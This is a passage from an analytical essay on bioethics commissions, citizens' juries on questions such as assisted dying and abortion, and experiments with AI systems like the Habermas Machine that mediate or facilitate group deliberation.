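By Gray's account, the National Commission cared more about finding recommendations its members could agree on than about arguing for them rigorously. Many philosophers think this is the wrong priority. Their main example is *Securing Access to Health Care*, a 1983 report by the President's Commission. The staff wanted it to say that people have a right to health care. Most commissioners did not, and the report instead described an obligation of society to provide access. Ronald Bayer, a critic quoted by Benjamin, objected that this took away the strongest political language available to people with poor care. Another critic, Baruch Brody, thought the commission should have set out rival theories of justice and asked the public to choose, because the country had no shared view of justice for the report to express.

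Morris Abram, who chaired the President's Commission, and the lawyer Susan Wolf argued that a commission needs to be nearly unanimous because it can only persuade, whereas a court's ruling takes effect even if the judges split. This overstates the need for unanimity. The Warnock Report included three dissents, and Parliament still wrote most of the report's scheme into law. But Abram and Wolf have a point about what legislators can use. The President's Council under Kass refused to seek consensus and gave Congress less to act on.

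On some questions, committee members also cannot honestly agree. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that spent two years considering whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion. Its members gave up on setting a policy, described the competing principles and left each decision to the patient and her doctor. This avoided a false consensus, but a woman's treatment could then depend on which doctor she had.

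Published dissent is a better answer to the philosophers' objection, because it lets a commission recommend something definite without pretending that everyone agrees. The National Commission printed dissents to its reports on the fetus and on children. When Gray asked former members and staff why some of its reports had succeeded, one reason they gave was its willingness to publish dissents instead of settling for a bland consensus.

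But dissents record only the losing side's views, and in the embryo example the winners, B and C, vote the same way for almost entirely different reasons. If later studies show that the benefit is large, B will change sides and the research will win by 2 to 1, but no study of the benefits could change C's vote. A commission that printed B's and C's reasons separately would tell legislators what kind of evidence could change the result and warn C that the ban might not last.

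## Which commission reports lasted, and what did they have in common?

Even when commissioners agreed on a recommendation, others had to act on it. The National Commission and its successor, the President's Commission, each published ten main reports between 1975 and 1983. Some changed the law, and others had no visible effect. In 1993 Gray tried to explain the difference by comparing reports from the same commission. Each commission kept the same chair and staff director for nearly all of its life, so its reports differed most in subject.

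### Counting citations

Gray searched databases of court cases, federal regulations, medical journals and law reviews for mentions of each report. Citations of the President's Commission's reports were very uneven. Courts cited *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, its 1983 report on when doctors may stop keeping a patient alive, 36 times, including three times in the Supreme Court. They cited *Defining Death* and the report on informed consent seven times each, two other reports once each, and the remaining five never. The report on life-sustaining treatment also received 40 per cent of the commission's citations in law reviews.

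These numbers are an incomplete measure of the reports' influence. *Defining Death* had its main effect on state statutes, which the databases didn't cover. The database of cases and regulations began in 1981, three years after the National Commission's last report, so it left out most of the rule-making the commission had prompted. It contained more court cases about the commission's advice on consent forms for the 1976 swine flu vaccine than about any of the ten reports, though that advice never became a report. A judge can also cite a report in passing or to disagree with it.

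Regulators and judges also used different reports. The President's Commission's first report on protecting research subjects got no citations in court but 37 in the Federal Register, where the American government publishes its rules, though several of these may concern the same rule. All 37 came from one recommendation, that every federal agency should follow the same regulations on human research. The agencies took about ten years to agree on what became the Common Rule, which is still in force. Yet five of the commission's former members and staff told Gray that the report was going unused. Gray suggests that they had reached the recommendation easily and found little of ethical interest in it.

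### Asking the people who wrote the reports

Gray also sent questionnaires to former members and to staff who had drafted reports. Six of the National Commission's nine living members replied, as did six of its seven staff. Only five of 18 members of the President's Commission replied, compared with nine of 12 staff. This fits the impression that its staff had done most of the thinking.

Respondents from the National Commission considered four of its reports successful: those on the fetus, children, the local boards that review research, and basic principles (the Belmont Report). All 12 said that the Belmont Report had influenced bioethics, though one complained that its three principles had become a "mantra". Respondents from the President's Commission agreed on only one clear success, the report on life-sustaining treatment, which 12 of the 14 rated very successful. *Defining Death* came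 second with nine.

Half of the National Commission's respondents thought its report on prisoners had been critical to policy, mainly because it helped to end most medical research in prisons, but they disagreed about whether ending that research was good.

People who spent years on a report have reason to believe it mattered, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to return the questionnaire. Gray, who had worked for both commissions, acknowledged that these methods were unlikely to bring out the harshest opinions. Nobody surveyed the patients, research subjects or officials the reports were meant to help.

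Insiders also can't know what would have happened without the commission. New Jersey's highest court ruled in 1976 that Karen Quinlan's ventilator could be switched off, seven years before the commission's report on life-sustaining treatment. Other courts might have reached similar rules anyway, though more slowly and with less agreement. The respondents are more convincing about their failures, since they had nothing to gain by admitting them.

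### Why reports failed

The National Commission's members and staff named three of its reports as failures. One was about whether the public, including rival scientists, should be able to read research proposals sent to the National Institutes of Health. Another was about the ethics of the government's own health services. The third, the Special Study, was supposed to examine what advances in biology and medicine would mean for society. Congress had added these subjects to a mandate that was mainly about research on people. Gray compares this to legislators attaching pet projects to a popular bill, and notes that none of the commissioners had been chosen for expertise in these subjects.

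The commission left most of the Special Study to a contractor, who had little contact with the members. The contractor surveyed experts using the Delphi method, which usually means polling them in several rounds and showing them the results between rounds. The staff director and several commissioners distrusted this method. The commission itself wrote only the first ten pages of the published volume, which Brian and Cook-Deegan put at 568 pages. They call the volume "barely coherent", though they credit it with the insight that biology would challenge ideas of what it means to be human.

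A report could still succeed when its subject was outside the commission's mandate. Congress never asked the President's Commission to study life-sustaining treatment. The commission chose the subject after questions about it came up during the work on *Defining Death*. The National Commission's three failures each lacked a member or senior staffer who cared about the subject. The President's Commission had fewer outright failures, probably because its staff director assigned people to every topic whether or not the members were interested.

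Even a careful report could fail if the agency it addressed did not want to act. The President's Commission report on compensating people injured in research is the clearest case. Respondents praised its analysis, but its only purpose was to change federal policy, and the health department did nothing. The commission had found few injuries, the research establishment opposed a change, and no outside group was pushing for one.

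Some of the staff blamed this failure on the lack of a law requiring the department to respond, like the one the National Commission had. They seem to have been mistaken, because Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, quotes the statute that gave the President's Commission the same power to require a response. Capron, who had directed the staff, thought the power was weaker than it looked, because only Congress could enforce it and nobody was left to complain once the commission had closed. Some of the staff seem to have forgotten about the power ten years later, which suggests it was of little use to them.

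Gray concluded that a commission's early reports have the best chance of being acted on, because officials can ignore recommendations that arrive just before it disbands. The report on life-sustaining treatment is a major exception. The commission published it in 1983 and closed at the end of that March. But judges and hospitals had to make decisions about patients, so they needed guidance whether or not anyone was promoting the report. Twelve respondents named outside interest in the subject as a major help, far more than did so for any other report.

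Luck also played a part. The commission released *Defining Death* on the same day that members of Congress introduced a constitutional amendment defining when life begins, and that evening Capron and a commissioner were on national television.

### What later evaluators concluded

Schwartz, in *A Broader Bioethics* (2017), finds that only two American reports indisputably transformed public policy, the Belmont Report and *Defining Death*. The list leaves out the report that Gray's respondents and the courts rated highest. That report had its effect mainly through judges and hospitals, so which reports qualify depends partly on what counts as policy. Schwartz also thinks citation counts overlook how commissions influence which subjects people regard as ethical problems. Over forty years, the commissions wrote mostly about research on human subjects and new biotechnology, and in the last two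 decades of that period they wrote almost nothing about the cost or quality of health care.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which reported on cloning, made 120 recommendations in six reports. RAND's *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* tracked how the president, Congress, professional societies and other countries responded to them. Tracking responses is better than counting mentions, but it can overrate a timid commission that recommends only what agencies were already planning to do. Commissions are tempted to be this cautious. Kaebnick (2017), in *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives*, recalls John Arras, a member of President Obama's commission, saying that it is hard for such a body not to "do paint-by-numbers ethics".

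Evaluators disagree about whether a commission should be permanent and whether its membership should change. Gray wanted each commission to have a fixed life and a fixed membership, because new members can reopen drafts that are nearly finished. Capron prefers a permanent body with staggered terms, and argues that new members connect it to the current administration and test whether its drafts persuade people who didn't write them.

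The history of *Securing Access to Health Care* supports Gray. President Reagan replaced eight of the eleven commissioners while the report was under way. In *Health Equity, History, and a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, Kolbe and Fins (2022) report that three members threatened not to sign because the draft seemed to favour national health insurance. One of them, H. Thomas Ballantine, refused. Capron's best example is the French national ethics committee. It has replaced its members as their terms expired since 1983, and had issued more than 120 reports by 2017. The two cases are compatible if the trouble comes from replacing most of a commission at once.

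### The United States without a commission

The last American commission held its final meeting in August 2016. *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, a 2022 paper by Wolf, Charo and colleagues, pointed out that the country had been without one since 2017. The presidents of two of the National Academies sent the paper to the White House with a letter asking President Biden to appoint a new commission. Neither Biden nor President Trump appears to have done so as of early December 2026.

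A similar gap followed when the President's Commission closed in 1983. Congress created a successor committee in 1988 and put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The board could not agree on how to fill a vacancy, and the committee shut down in 1990 without publishing anything. The next general commission did not meet until 1996.

The President's Commission had its greatest successes in state legislatures and courts. Rockefeller Institute's *Bioethics Panel* argues that a president's commission may have little influence because these bodies, along with professional societies and insurers, make American policy on subjects such as assisted reproduction. That is a fair description of American policymaking, but the Commission's successes show that a national commission can influence policy made elsewhere. The recent attempt to revise the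 legal definition of death failed without a national commission to bring the two sides together, though a commission might have failed as well.

### Four fields compared

The table lists features that might explain why some of the questions in this history were settled and others weren't. For each question, it covers the country that did the most to settle it or fought over it most publicly, except for gene editing, where it covers the international bodies.

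| | IVF and embryo research (Britain) | Transplantation (United States) | Cloning (United States) | Heritable gene editing (international) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: academies mostly set their own questions |
| Mixed membership | Yes | Yes, after the Harvard committee | Yes | Mostly scientists at first |
| Published reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
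| Countable rule | Yes, 14 days | Points for organs, bedside tests for death | A simple ban for babies, nothing agreed for embryos | No |
| Body to enforce it | HFEA | Organ network; for death, doctors and courts | Food and Drug Administration, whose power is disputed | None |
| Legislative vote | Yes, in 1990 | Yes, in Congress and most states | House of Representatives and some states only | None internationally; many national bans |
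| Review date | No | No | Proposed, but not in federal law | Proposed, never adopted |
| Result | In force since 1990, now under pressure | Mostly in force since the 1980s, with growing strain over death | No federal ban; no known cloned baby | No shared rule; three edited children |

In every field, commissions published their reasons, so publishing them can't explain why some succeeded and others failed, though it may still be necessary for success. Clear mandates and mixed membership don't explain much either, because American cloning policy had both and still ended in deadlock. Neither of the two lasting settlements had a review date, so a rule can last without one, though a review date may make it easier to revise.

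A legislative vote and a body to enforce the rule are the two features that best match which reports lasted. They nearly always occur together, so we can't tell from the table which of them matters. The definition of death is a partial exception. It has lasted for over forty years without a regulator like the HFEA, perhaps because doctors wanted the rule and had little reason to break it.

Four cases are far too few to prove any of this, since seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways. If someone filled in the table by tossing a coin for each feature in each field, a particular feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching the pattern of success and failure exactly, but the chance that at least one of the seven would match is about 36 per cent. The cases also aren't independent, since Britain's law on cloning grew out of its law on IVF and some of the same people sat on several American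 bodies. And the fields differed in ways the table leaves out, such as how many people wanted the technology.

A more useful comparison is between the American Ethics Advisory Board and the Warnock Committee, which proposed nearly the same limit on embryo research. Only Britain put its limit to a vote in Parliament and set up a regulator. The two countries differ in many other ways, though, and some scholars think those differences explain the outcome better than procedure does.

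*Borderlands of Life* (Jasanoff and Metzler) compares how the United States, Britain and Germany have treated IVF embryos, and traces the differences to each country's "bioconstitutional foundations", roughly its basic understanding of what the state owes to human life. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff 2005) had already found systematic differences among the same three countries over abortion, assisted reproduction and stem cells. If that explanation is right, a commission may mostly put into words what its country was already inclined to do.

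Germany fits this account well, since its parliament banned destructive embryo research in the same year that Britain's allowed it. The House of Commons fits less well, because MPs backed a ban in 1985 but voted to allow the research in 1990, and Britain's basic understanding of the state can hardly have changed in five years. National traditions probably affect which rules a country will consider more than whether it manages to adopt one and keep it, which probably depends more on procedure.

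## Does deliberation by ordinary citizens make the answers more legitimate?

Governments appointed the members of the Warnock Committee and the National Commission, mostly from the professions. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* defends the 14-day rule as a worthwhile compromise but criticizes Warnock's committee for reaching it "behind closed doors". American commissions have to meet in public, and Capron thinks this has made members and witnesses more careful about accuracy. But spectators had no vote and could speak only in the time set aside for comments.

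### What experts leave out

Some critics think appointed experts also change the question. In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans studied what scientists, theologians and others had written about human genetic engineering since the late 1950s. Early writers argued about ends, such as whether humans should try to improve their own species and what would count as an improvement. Evans calls this substantive rationality, a term from Max Weber. In formal rationality, people take an end such as relieving suffering as given and consider only whether a technique serves it.

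*Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?* (Wolpe, 2003) summarises Evans's argument that formal arguments pushed out substantive ones because of a contest for authority. Theologians were alarming the public, and legislators were considering limits on research. Scientists stopped talking about improving humanity and said they only wanted to cure disease. They also steered the debate into advisory commissions, which had little power. Bioethicists filled the seats and, in Evans's view, ended up serving the scientists' goals. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* describes later work in which Evans emphasised the officials who gave bioethicists their role. These officials wanted an abstract method that could be presented as expressing a common morality in a divided country.

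The history of Asilomar gives this account some support. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how American debate moved, after the conference, from the morality of altering human beings to the danger of escaping microbes and the regulation of laboratories. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to ask Paul Berg about the moral and political implications of genetic engineering, but the conference's agenda did not include altering human beings.

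Wolpe admires Evans's book but objects that Evans counts people as bioethicists only if they argue formally. This leaves out Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics. Wolpe adds that bioethicists argue about ultimate ends almost endlessly, in journals and on the radio. Commissions may have good reason to avoid such arguments, since a liberal democracy leaves them to newspapers, pulpits and conversations at work.

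These objections weaken Evans's account of bioethicists more than his account of commissions. The religious leaders' complaint about scientists "playing God" eventually led to a list of questions for researchers to answer. Kass's council, however, did debate ends at length. Evans later joined the committee that wrote the National Academies' 2017 report on genome editing. An earlier summit had asked for societal consensus, but the report proposed ten criteria instead.

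Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of science, makes a more basic criticism in *Experiments in Democracy* (2017), a history of American disputes over embryo research. Many commissions tried to rely on reasons that citizens of any religion could accept, which Rawls called public reason. Hurlbut argues that they decided in advance which arguments qualified and deferred to scientists in doing so. The British quarrel over the word "pre-embryo" was about whether biologists should define the embryo before the moral discussion starts. If they do, a person who calls it a child seems to have misunderstood the facts.

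The usual defence is that commissions only clarify the options, and elected politicians choose. Brian and Cook-Deegan give the example of President Clinton, who accepted only part of the embryo panel's advice. This defence works well against the charge that experts govern, but less well against Hurlbut, because politicians who choose from a commission's options also inherit its framing. They can still ignore that framing, as MPs did when they backed Enoch Powell's bill a few months after the Warnock Committee declined to say whether an embryo is a person.

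### How a citizens' jury works

Another answer is to let ordinary citizens deliberate. Ned Crosby, an American, developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s. England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying, held in 2024, considered whether health professionals should be allowed to prescribe or administer lethal drugs to patients who ask to die. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics commissioned it with funding from a charity and took no position on the question. One of the organisers wrote in Civil Service World's *We ran England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying* that most evidence of public opinion came from polls and surveys, and that campaign groups had collected much of it.

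The first step is random selection. *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025) reports that recruiters wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and 147 people volunteered. An algorithm then drew 34 of them at random, within targets that made the group resemble England in age, sex, ethnicity, education, disability, region and local deprivation. It also matched the group to the country's opinions on assisted dying, as measured by a survey of 2,031 people. Four withdrew before the start, and the other 30 each received £440.

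The jurors then heard evidence. They met for a total of 24 hours over eight weeks, first online and finally in person in London. The organisers told them whether each speaker was an "informant", who described the facts, or an "advocate". Advocates came in opposing pairs. Four specialists, chosen for a balance of views, checked the material, and two legal academics known as Jury Friends attended every session to answer questions. There was at least one lapse, when a speaker in the second session posted unsupported claims in the online chat. Another speaker challenged the claims, and the organisers then limited the chat to the jurors and the Jury Friends.

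Between presentations, professional facilitators led discussions in small groups. They changed the groups from session to session so that jurors heard from different people, and took notes in the jurors' own words. (Researchers have begun to test AI systems for parts of this job.)

On the last day, each juror had ten votes to spread over a list of reasons for changing the law and ten more for a list of reasons against. Stopping pain and having the option to end one's life came top of the first list, with 12 votes each. The fear that people would misuse the law without proper safeguards came top of the second, also with 12. Two jurors were ill, so 28 voted on whether to change the law. Twenty favoured changing it, seven did not, and one was undecided.

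For the final report, the jurors wrote a joint statement of their principles, and the research agency that ran the sessions analysed more than 80 hours of recordings. Agencies have some freedom in how they write the report. According to the summary by Hopkins and colleagues, the jury did not want assisted dying for people who were suffering intolerably but not terminally ill. The vote was less clear. Jurors cast 22 votes for including terminal illness, nine for including intolerable physical suffering, and none for excluding either. Each juror could put several votes on one item, so nobody can tell how many jurors cast those nine.

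### Did anyone change their mind?

The organisers recorded the jurors' opinions at recruitment, so we can compare the same 28 people before and after.

| Should the law allow assisted dying? | At the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 17 | 20 |
| No | 5 | 7 |
| Undecided or neutral | 6 | 1 |

At least five people must have changed position, and the number could be much higher, because moves in opposite directions would cancel out. The number strongly in favour rose from 10 to 16. Some jurors told the evaluator that they had changed their minds and then changed them back. One, who began in favour, had "a bit of a wobble" after hearing some disabled people's fears about how others would see their lives. The organisers didn't track which evidence changed each juror's mind.

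Mostly, jurors who had been unsure made up their minds, some in favour and some against. The final result, 71 per cent in favour, was close to the 69 and 70 per cent in the organisers' two national surveys. This suggests that studying the subject would change the public's overall view little, if at all. The jury was more useful on the details. In the second survey, 70 per cent of people accepted a rule that patients must have six months or less to live, but the jurors could not agree on any time limit. One recalled that their mother died seven days after doctors had given her a year to live.

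### Who gets to be a juror?

Only about 2 per cent of the letters produced a volunteer. People who volunteer to spend 24 hours discussing death probably care more about the subject than most people do. Several jurors had worked in health or social care, some of them with dying people. Matching a jury to the population by age and opinion does not correct for this self-selection.

It can also leave gaps. Two of the 34 people selected had a disability that limited them a lot, but neither was among the 28 who voted. About 7 per cent of people in England have such a disability, and pressure on disabled people was one of the jury's main worries. Their absence may not have changed the result, since disabled people in the surveys were more in favour of legalisation than other people were. But a disabled opponent of the law would have good reason to feel left out.

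The campaign group Care Not Killing made a different objection, reported in SPUC's *Citizens’ jury that backed assisted suicide law not “impartial”, campaigners warn*. It said the jury was not impartial because 17 of the 28 voters had favoured a change in the law from the beginning. The organisers replied that they had deliberately reproduced the spread of opinion in the country. Their answer seems right, because an evenly split jury would have given opponents several times their share of the population, and these 28 were a little less favourable to a change than the public. The campaigners' comparison with a court is misleading, because a court needs jurors with no view of the case, while a citizens' jury is supposed to represent people who already have views. But the unequal split meant that opponents were outnumbered in most small groups.

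The jury was also very small. Even if it had been a random sample, a vote of 20 out of 28 would be compatible with public support from about 53 to 85 per cent. The organisers replied that they used the jury to explore people's reasons and the surveys to measure how many people held each view. That distinction is reasonable, although the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2024) began its announcement with the jury's conclusion that the law should change.

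Leah Holmes Consulting's *Evaluation of a Citizens’ Jury and survey process exploring public views* (2025), which the organisers commissioned, calls the project "outstanding". Its most useful finding is that 27 of the 28 jurors who voted felt nobody had pushed them towards a decision, and the other felt this had perhaps happened occasionally. Jurors who opposed the change found the experience as worthwhile as the rest did, so the losing side of the jury seems to have accepted the process.

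### Who frames the question?

Evans and Hurlbut could make the same complaints about citizens' juries that they made about commissions, because somebody still has to choose the question and the witnesses. The English organisers tried to limit this influence by asking what should happen if the law stayed the same. Jurors answered by calling for better palliative care and an end to prosecuting people who help a relative travel to a foreign clinic.

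Experts had more control over four American forums on human genome editing, held in Phoenix, Boston, Waco and online (Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues, 2024, *Governing with public engagement*). Researchers interviewed 30 specialists and used the interviews to write scenarios of plausible futures. Across the forums, 150 members of the public discussed the scenarios, and the researchers sorted their comments into themes. Some of the specialists then helped write the policy proposals.

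*Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* warns against limiting the public to reacting to scientists' accounts of which scenarios are realistic, and this design is open to that criticism. The participants mostly wanted editing aimed at disease, with strict oversight and fair access, and they worried about cost, unintended effects and rogue scientists. Most prominently, they demanded a new global body to govern the technology. The experts thought universal agreement among nations was probably unachievable, and relied more on professional societies, research funders, journals and cooperation between national regulators. They also proposed an agency, sponsored by the World Health Organization, to receive anonymous warnings about irresponsible research. The experts may well be right about what is feasible, but the participants did not vote on the final proposals, so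 we don't know whether they thought their demand had been met.

The forums can't show what Americans in general think, either. Forty-six per cent of the participants called themselves liberal, compared with roughly a quarter of American adults. Barlevy and colleagues do not report how many people changed their minds.

Two citizens' juries have considered embryo editing more directly. In 2021 about two dozen members of the Australian public met for four days in Canberra to discuss when human genome editing might be acceptable. A British jury in 2022 had 21 members, all with personal experience of genetic conditions, either their own or a relative's. Most of them voted that the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. They knew far more than most people about living with such a condition, so their reasons deserve attention. But the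 organisers picked them for that experience, so their vote doesn't show what the rest of the country would accept. Neither Britain nor Australia has legalised the practice since.

### Do other people accept the result?

Legitimacy depends mainly on people who did not take part in the deliberation, and there is surprisingly little evidence about them. The designers of the second English survey missed an obvious chance to collect some. They based the questions on the jury's findings but never mentioned the jury, because they did not want to seem to be testing its conclusions. If they had told half the respondents about the jury and its vote, they could have measured whether this made opponents more willing to accept a new law.

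The evaluator asked outsiders whether they trusted the findings, but only seven of the 27 people at an online event for a parliamentary group answered. Six found them credible and the seventh worried about the sample. The political scientist James Pow and colleagues found, in research on Northern Ireland published in 2020, that people were more likely to see such a body as legitimate if they thought its members were like themselves. That helps explain why organisers work so hard on recruitment, and why gaps in the membership matter. The Nuffield Council's later summit on the 14-day rule had over 100 members, which made such gaps easier to avoid.

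Outside evaluations are also rare. The network that ran the American genome editing forums had earlier held citizens' forums on NASA's asteroid plans. Reynolds looked for an independent assessment of the asteroid forums and found only a passage in a government audit repeating NASA's own statement that they had been useful.

Ireland's assembly on abortion faced a much harder test, because the whole electorate voted afterwards. Its members met on five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Eighty-seven per cent voted against keeping the constitutional ban unchanged, and 64 per cent wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, though they disagreed about how late in pregnancy. This went further than many politicians had expected. After holding its own hearings, a parliamentary committee recommended removing the ban and allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66.4 per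 cent of voters approved removing the ban, and abortion services began the following January.

The assembly probably didn't persuade many of those voters. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly seems to have influenced politicians more. They had avoided the subject for decades and could now point to a group of ordinary people who had studied it and wanted change. Having voted on the question themselves gave the losing third of voters a stronger reason to accept the outcome than anything the assembly did.

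Later Irish votes show that an assembly's approval doesn't guarantee the public's. In March 2024, voters rejected two constitutional amendments that the government had proposed after an assembly on gender equality, one on the family (by 68 per cent) and one on care (by 74 per cent). The government had weakened the assembly's proposal on care, so voters were partly rejecting the government's wording.

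### Why Parliament could ignore the jury

The English jury had much less influence. By the time the evaluator finished in May 2025, the committee of MPs examining an assisted dying bill had referred to the project four times. Two of those references were to the first survey, and only one MP had asked what citizens' juries had found. Three outsiders attended the organisers' online briefing before the bill's first big vote.

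The Commons backed the bill in November 2024 and again in June 2025, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords, where opponents had drawn out the debate. Supporters then brought back an almost identical bill. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), a briefing for MPs, noted that it matched the jury's views in requiring a terminal illness and mental capacity. The jury had also wanted doctors to be able to administer the drugs to patients too ill to take them unaided, which the bill did not allow. Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026) reported that MPs rejected the new bill by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026. One MP, a cancer surgeon, said his predictions of whether a patient had six months to live were "as often wrong as I am right", a problem jurors had raised two years earlier.

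Parliament had not asked for the English jury's advice and had no duty to respond to it, just as no official had to respond to the American Ethics Advisory Board's report. In Ireland, by contrast, the resolution that created the citizens' assembly committed the government to responding to each recommendation. Jersey's legislature approved plans for assisted dying in May 2024, after a citizens' jury there had considered the question. Two small jurisdictions are too few to prove that a formal link to the legislature makes politicians more likely to act on citizens' recommendations, and politicians who set up an assembly may already be inclined to act.

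It is also hard to fault MPs for voting the other way. Voters can remove an MP over a decision they dislike, but they cannot remove 28 jurors drawn by lot. The jury could reasonably expect an explanation from MPs who disagreed with it, but nobody was obliged to give one. Mullock (2026), who had been one of the two Jury Friends, wrote in *Assisted dying’s journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, a month after the defeat, that the debate was far from over.

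## Can AI help groups of people deliberate about moral questions?

Citizens' juries need facilitators for their discussions, and both juries and commissions need someone to turn what members said into a text they can accept. Researchers have been testing whether large language models can help with these two tasks.

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

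### How the Habermas Machine works

Each member of a group privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, the reasons for it, without ever talking to the other members. A language model uses all the paragraphs to draft 16 statements that the group might endorse. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

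The program repeats this to produce several winning drafts, which the participants rank themselves. Each participant then criticizes the top draft, the models use the criticisms to produce revised drafts, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original statement and the revised one. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes. The researchers had trained the first model on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings of them.

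Suppose five people consider whether Parliament should let scientists grow human embryos for 28 days instead of 14. Asha, who has had three miscarriages, and Ben, who works in a laboratory, want the research to go ahead. Carol thinks it is wrong to destroy any embryo. Dan would keep the present limit because he expects 28 days to become 60. Ewa leans towards 28 days but cares mostly about supervision. For simplicity, suppose there are only three drafts, with these predicted rankings (1 is the favourite).

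| | Extend the limit to 28 days | Keep the limit at 14 days | Only Parliament should change the limit, and all research should need a licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Carol | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dan | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ewa | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The voting rule compares the drafts two at a time. The draft about Parliament beats the 28-day draft by three to two, because Carol, Dan and Ewa prefer it. It also beats the 14-day draft by three to two, with the votes of Asha, Ben and Ewa, so it wins. If the program had simply counted first choices, this draft would have come last. (The researchers used the Schulze method, which can also pick a winner when no draft beats all the others, and which stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.)

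The winning draft doesn't answer the question, and Asha would probably point this out in her criticism. Carol might complain that it leaves out people who object to all embryo research. A revised draft could read: "Most of us would allow research up to 28 days under licence. One of us would keep the present limit, and one of us thinks it is wrong to destroy an embryo at any stage." All five could endorse that, but Carol would be agreeing only that it describes her disagreement accurately, without accepting a 28-day limit.

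Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't fully share the view it expresses. This makes the study's endorsement scores hard to compare with people's acceptance of a rule. Even the Warnock Committee's dissenters could have endorsed an accurate summary of the committee's disagreements.

### What the first experiments found

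The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the others. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time.

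The machine did modestly better than amateurs. Its statements were also about a fifth longer, although people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

Agreement within groups also grew by about eight points on average, measured as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. However, groups seemed to converge just as much in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from having any mediator who collects views privately and proposes a text. If so, AI mainly makes such mediation cheaper.

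Supporters often cite the weight that the statements gave to minority views. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held the minority position. Using a numerical measure of the text, the researchers estimated that minority opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first drafts and 36 per cent after the criticisms. But people's own opinions were more likely to move towards the majority, which grew in about 30 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. So a minority can gain weight in the statement while losing supporters in the group. The experiments don't show whether the people who joined the majority were persuaded or just went along with the others.

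The team then ran a "virtual citizens' assembly" with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. It lasted three hours in total and had no expert witnesses, so it left out much of what a citizens' jury does. After deliberating, 75 per cent wanted to reduce the number of people in prison, up from 60 per cent, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

### Facilitators in a live discussion

Other systems join live conversations. In the clearest success so far, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and the group could find the right answer only by pooling it. The AI facilitator, which did not have the correct answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. With the facilitator, 52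 of 92 groups chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 without it.

A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to agree. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether such a facilitator would help when there is no correct answer. It might still help a bioethics commission with factual questions, since an embryologist, a lawyer and a patient each know things the others don't.

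The result was less encouraging when people had to decide what mattered to them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. They talked in groups of three, and each five-minute discussion covered three charities. In the larger of the two experiments, each group had one discussion without AI, one with an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI facilitator that also asked questions and pressed for reasons. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but most groups agreed closely after talking anyway, which left little room for improvement.

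Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't support this. The gap between how much the most and least talkative members spoke was about the same with AI as without it, and people took slightly fewer turns. They also didn't report feeling more heard in surveys after each round. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". This is a serious problem for using participants' satisfaction as evidence that a process was fair.

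AI can also help before the discussion starts. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, gave some participants seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The researchers told the chatbot to stay neutral. Other participants answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. All 1,173 participants then discussed a policy in groups of three.

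Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions than the video groups, with fuller reasons and more respect for counterarguments. The effect was fairly small. A randomly chosen chatbot group would score higher than a randomly chosen video group about 59 per cent of the time. The improvement came mainly from groups whose members disagreed, which is where a commission would need it. One weakness is that the language model behind the chatbot also scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and some human judgements.

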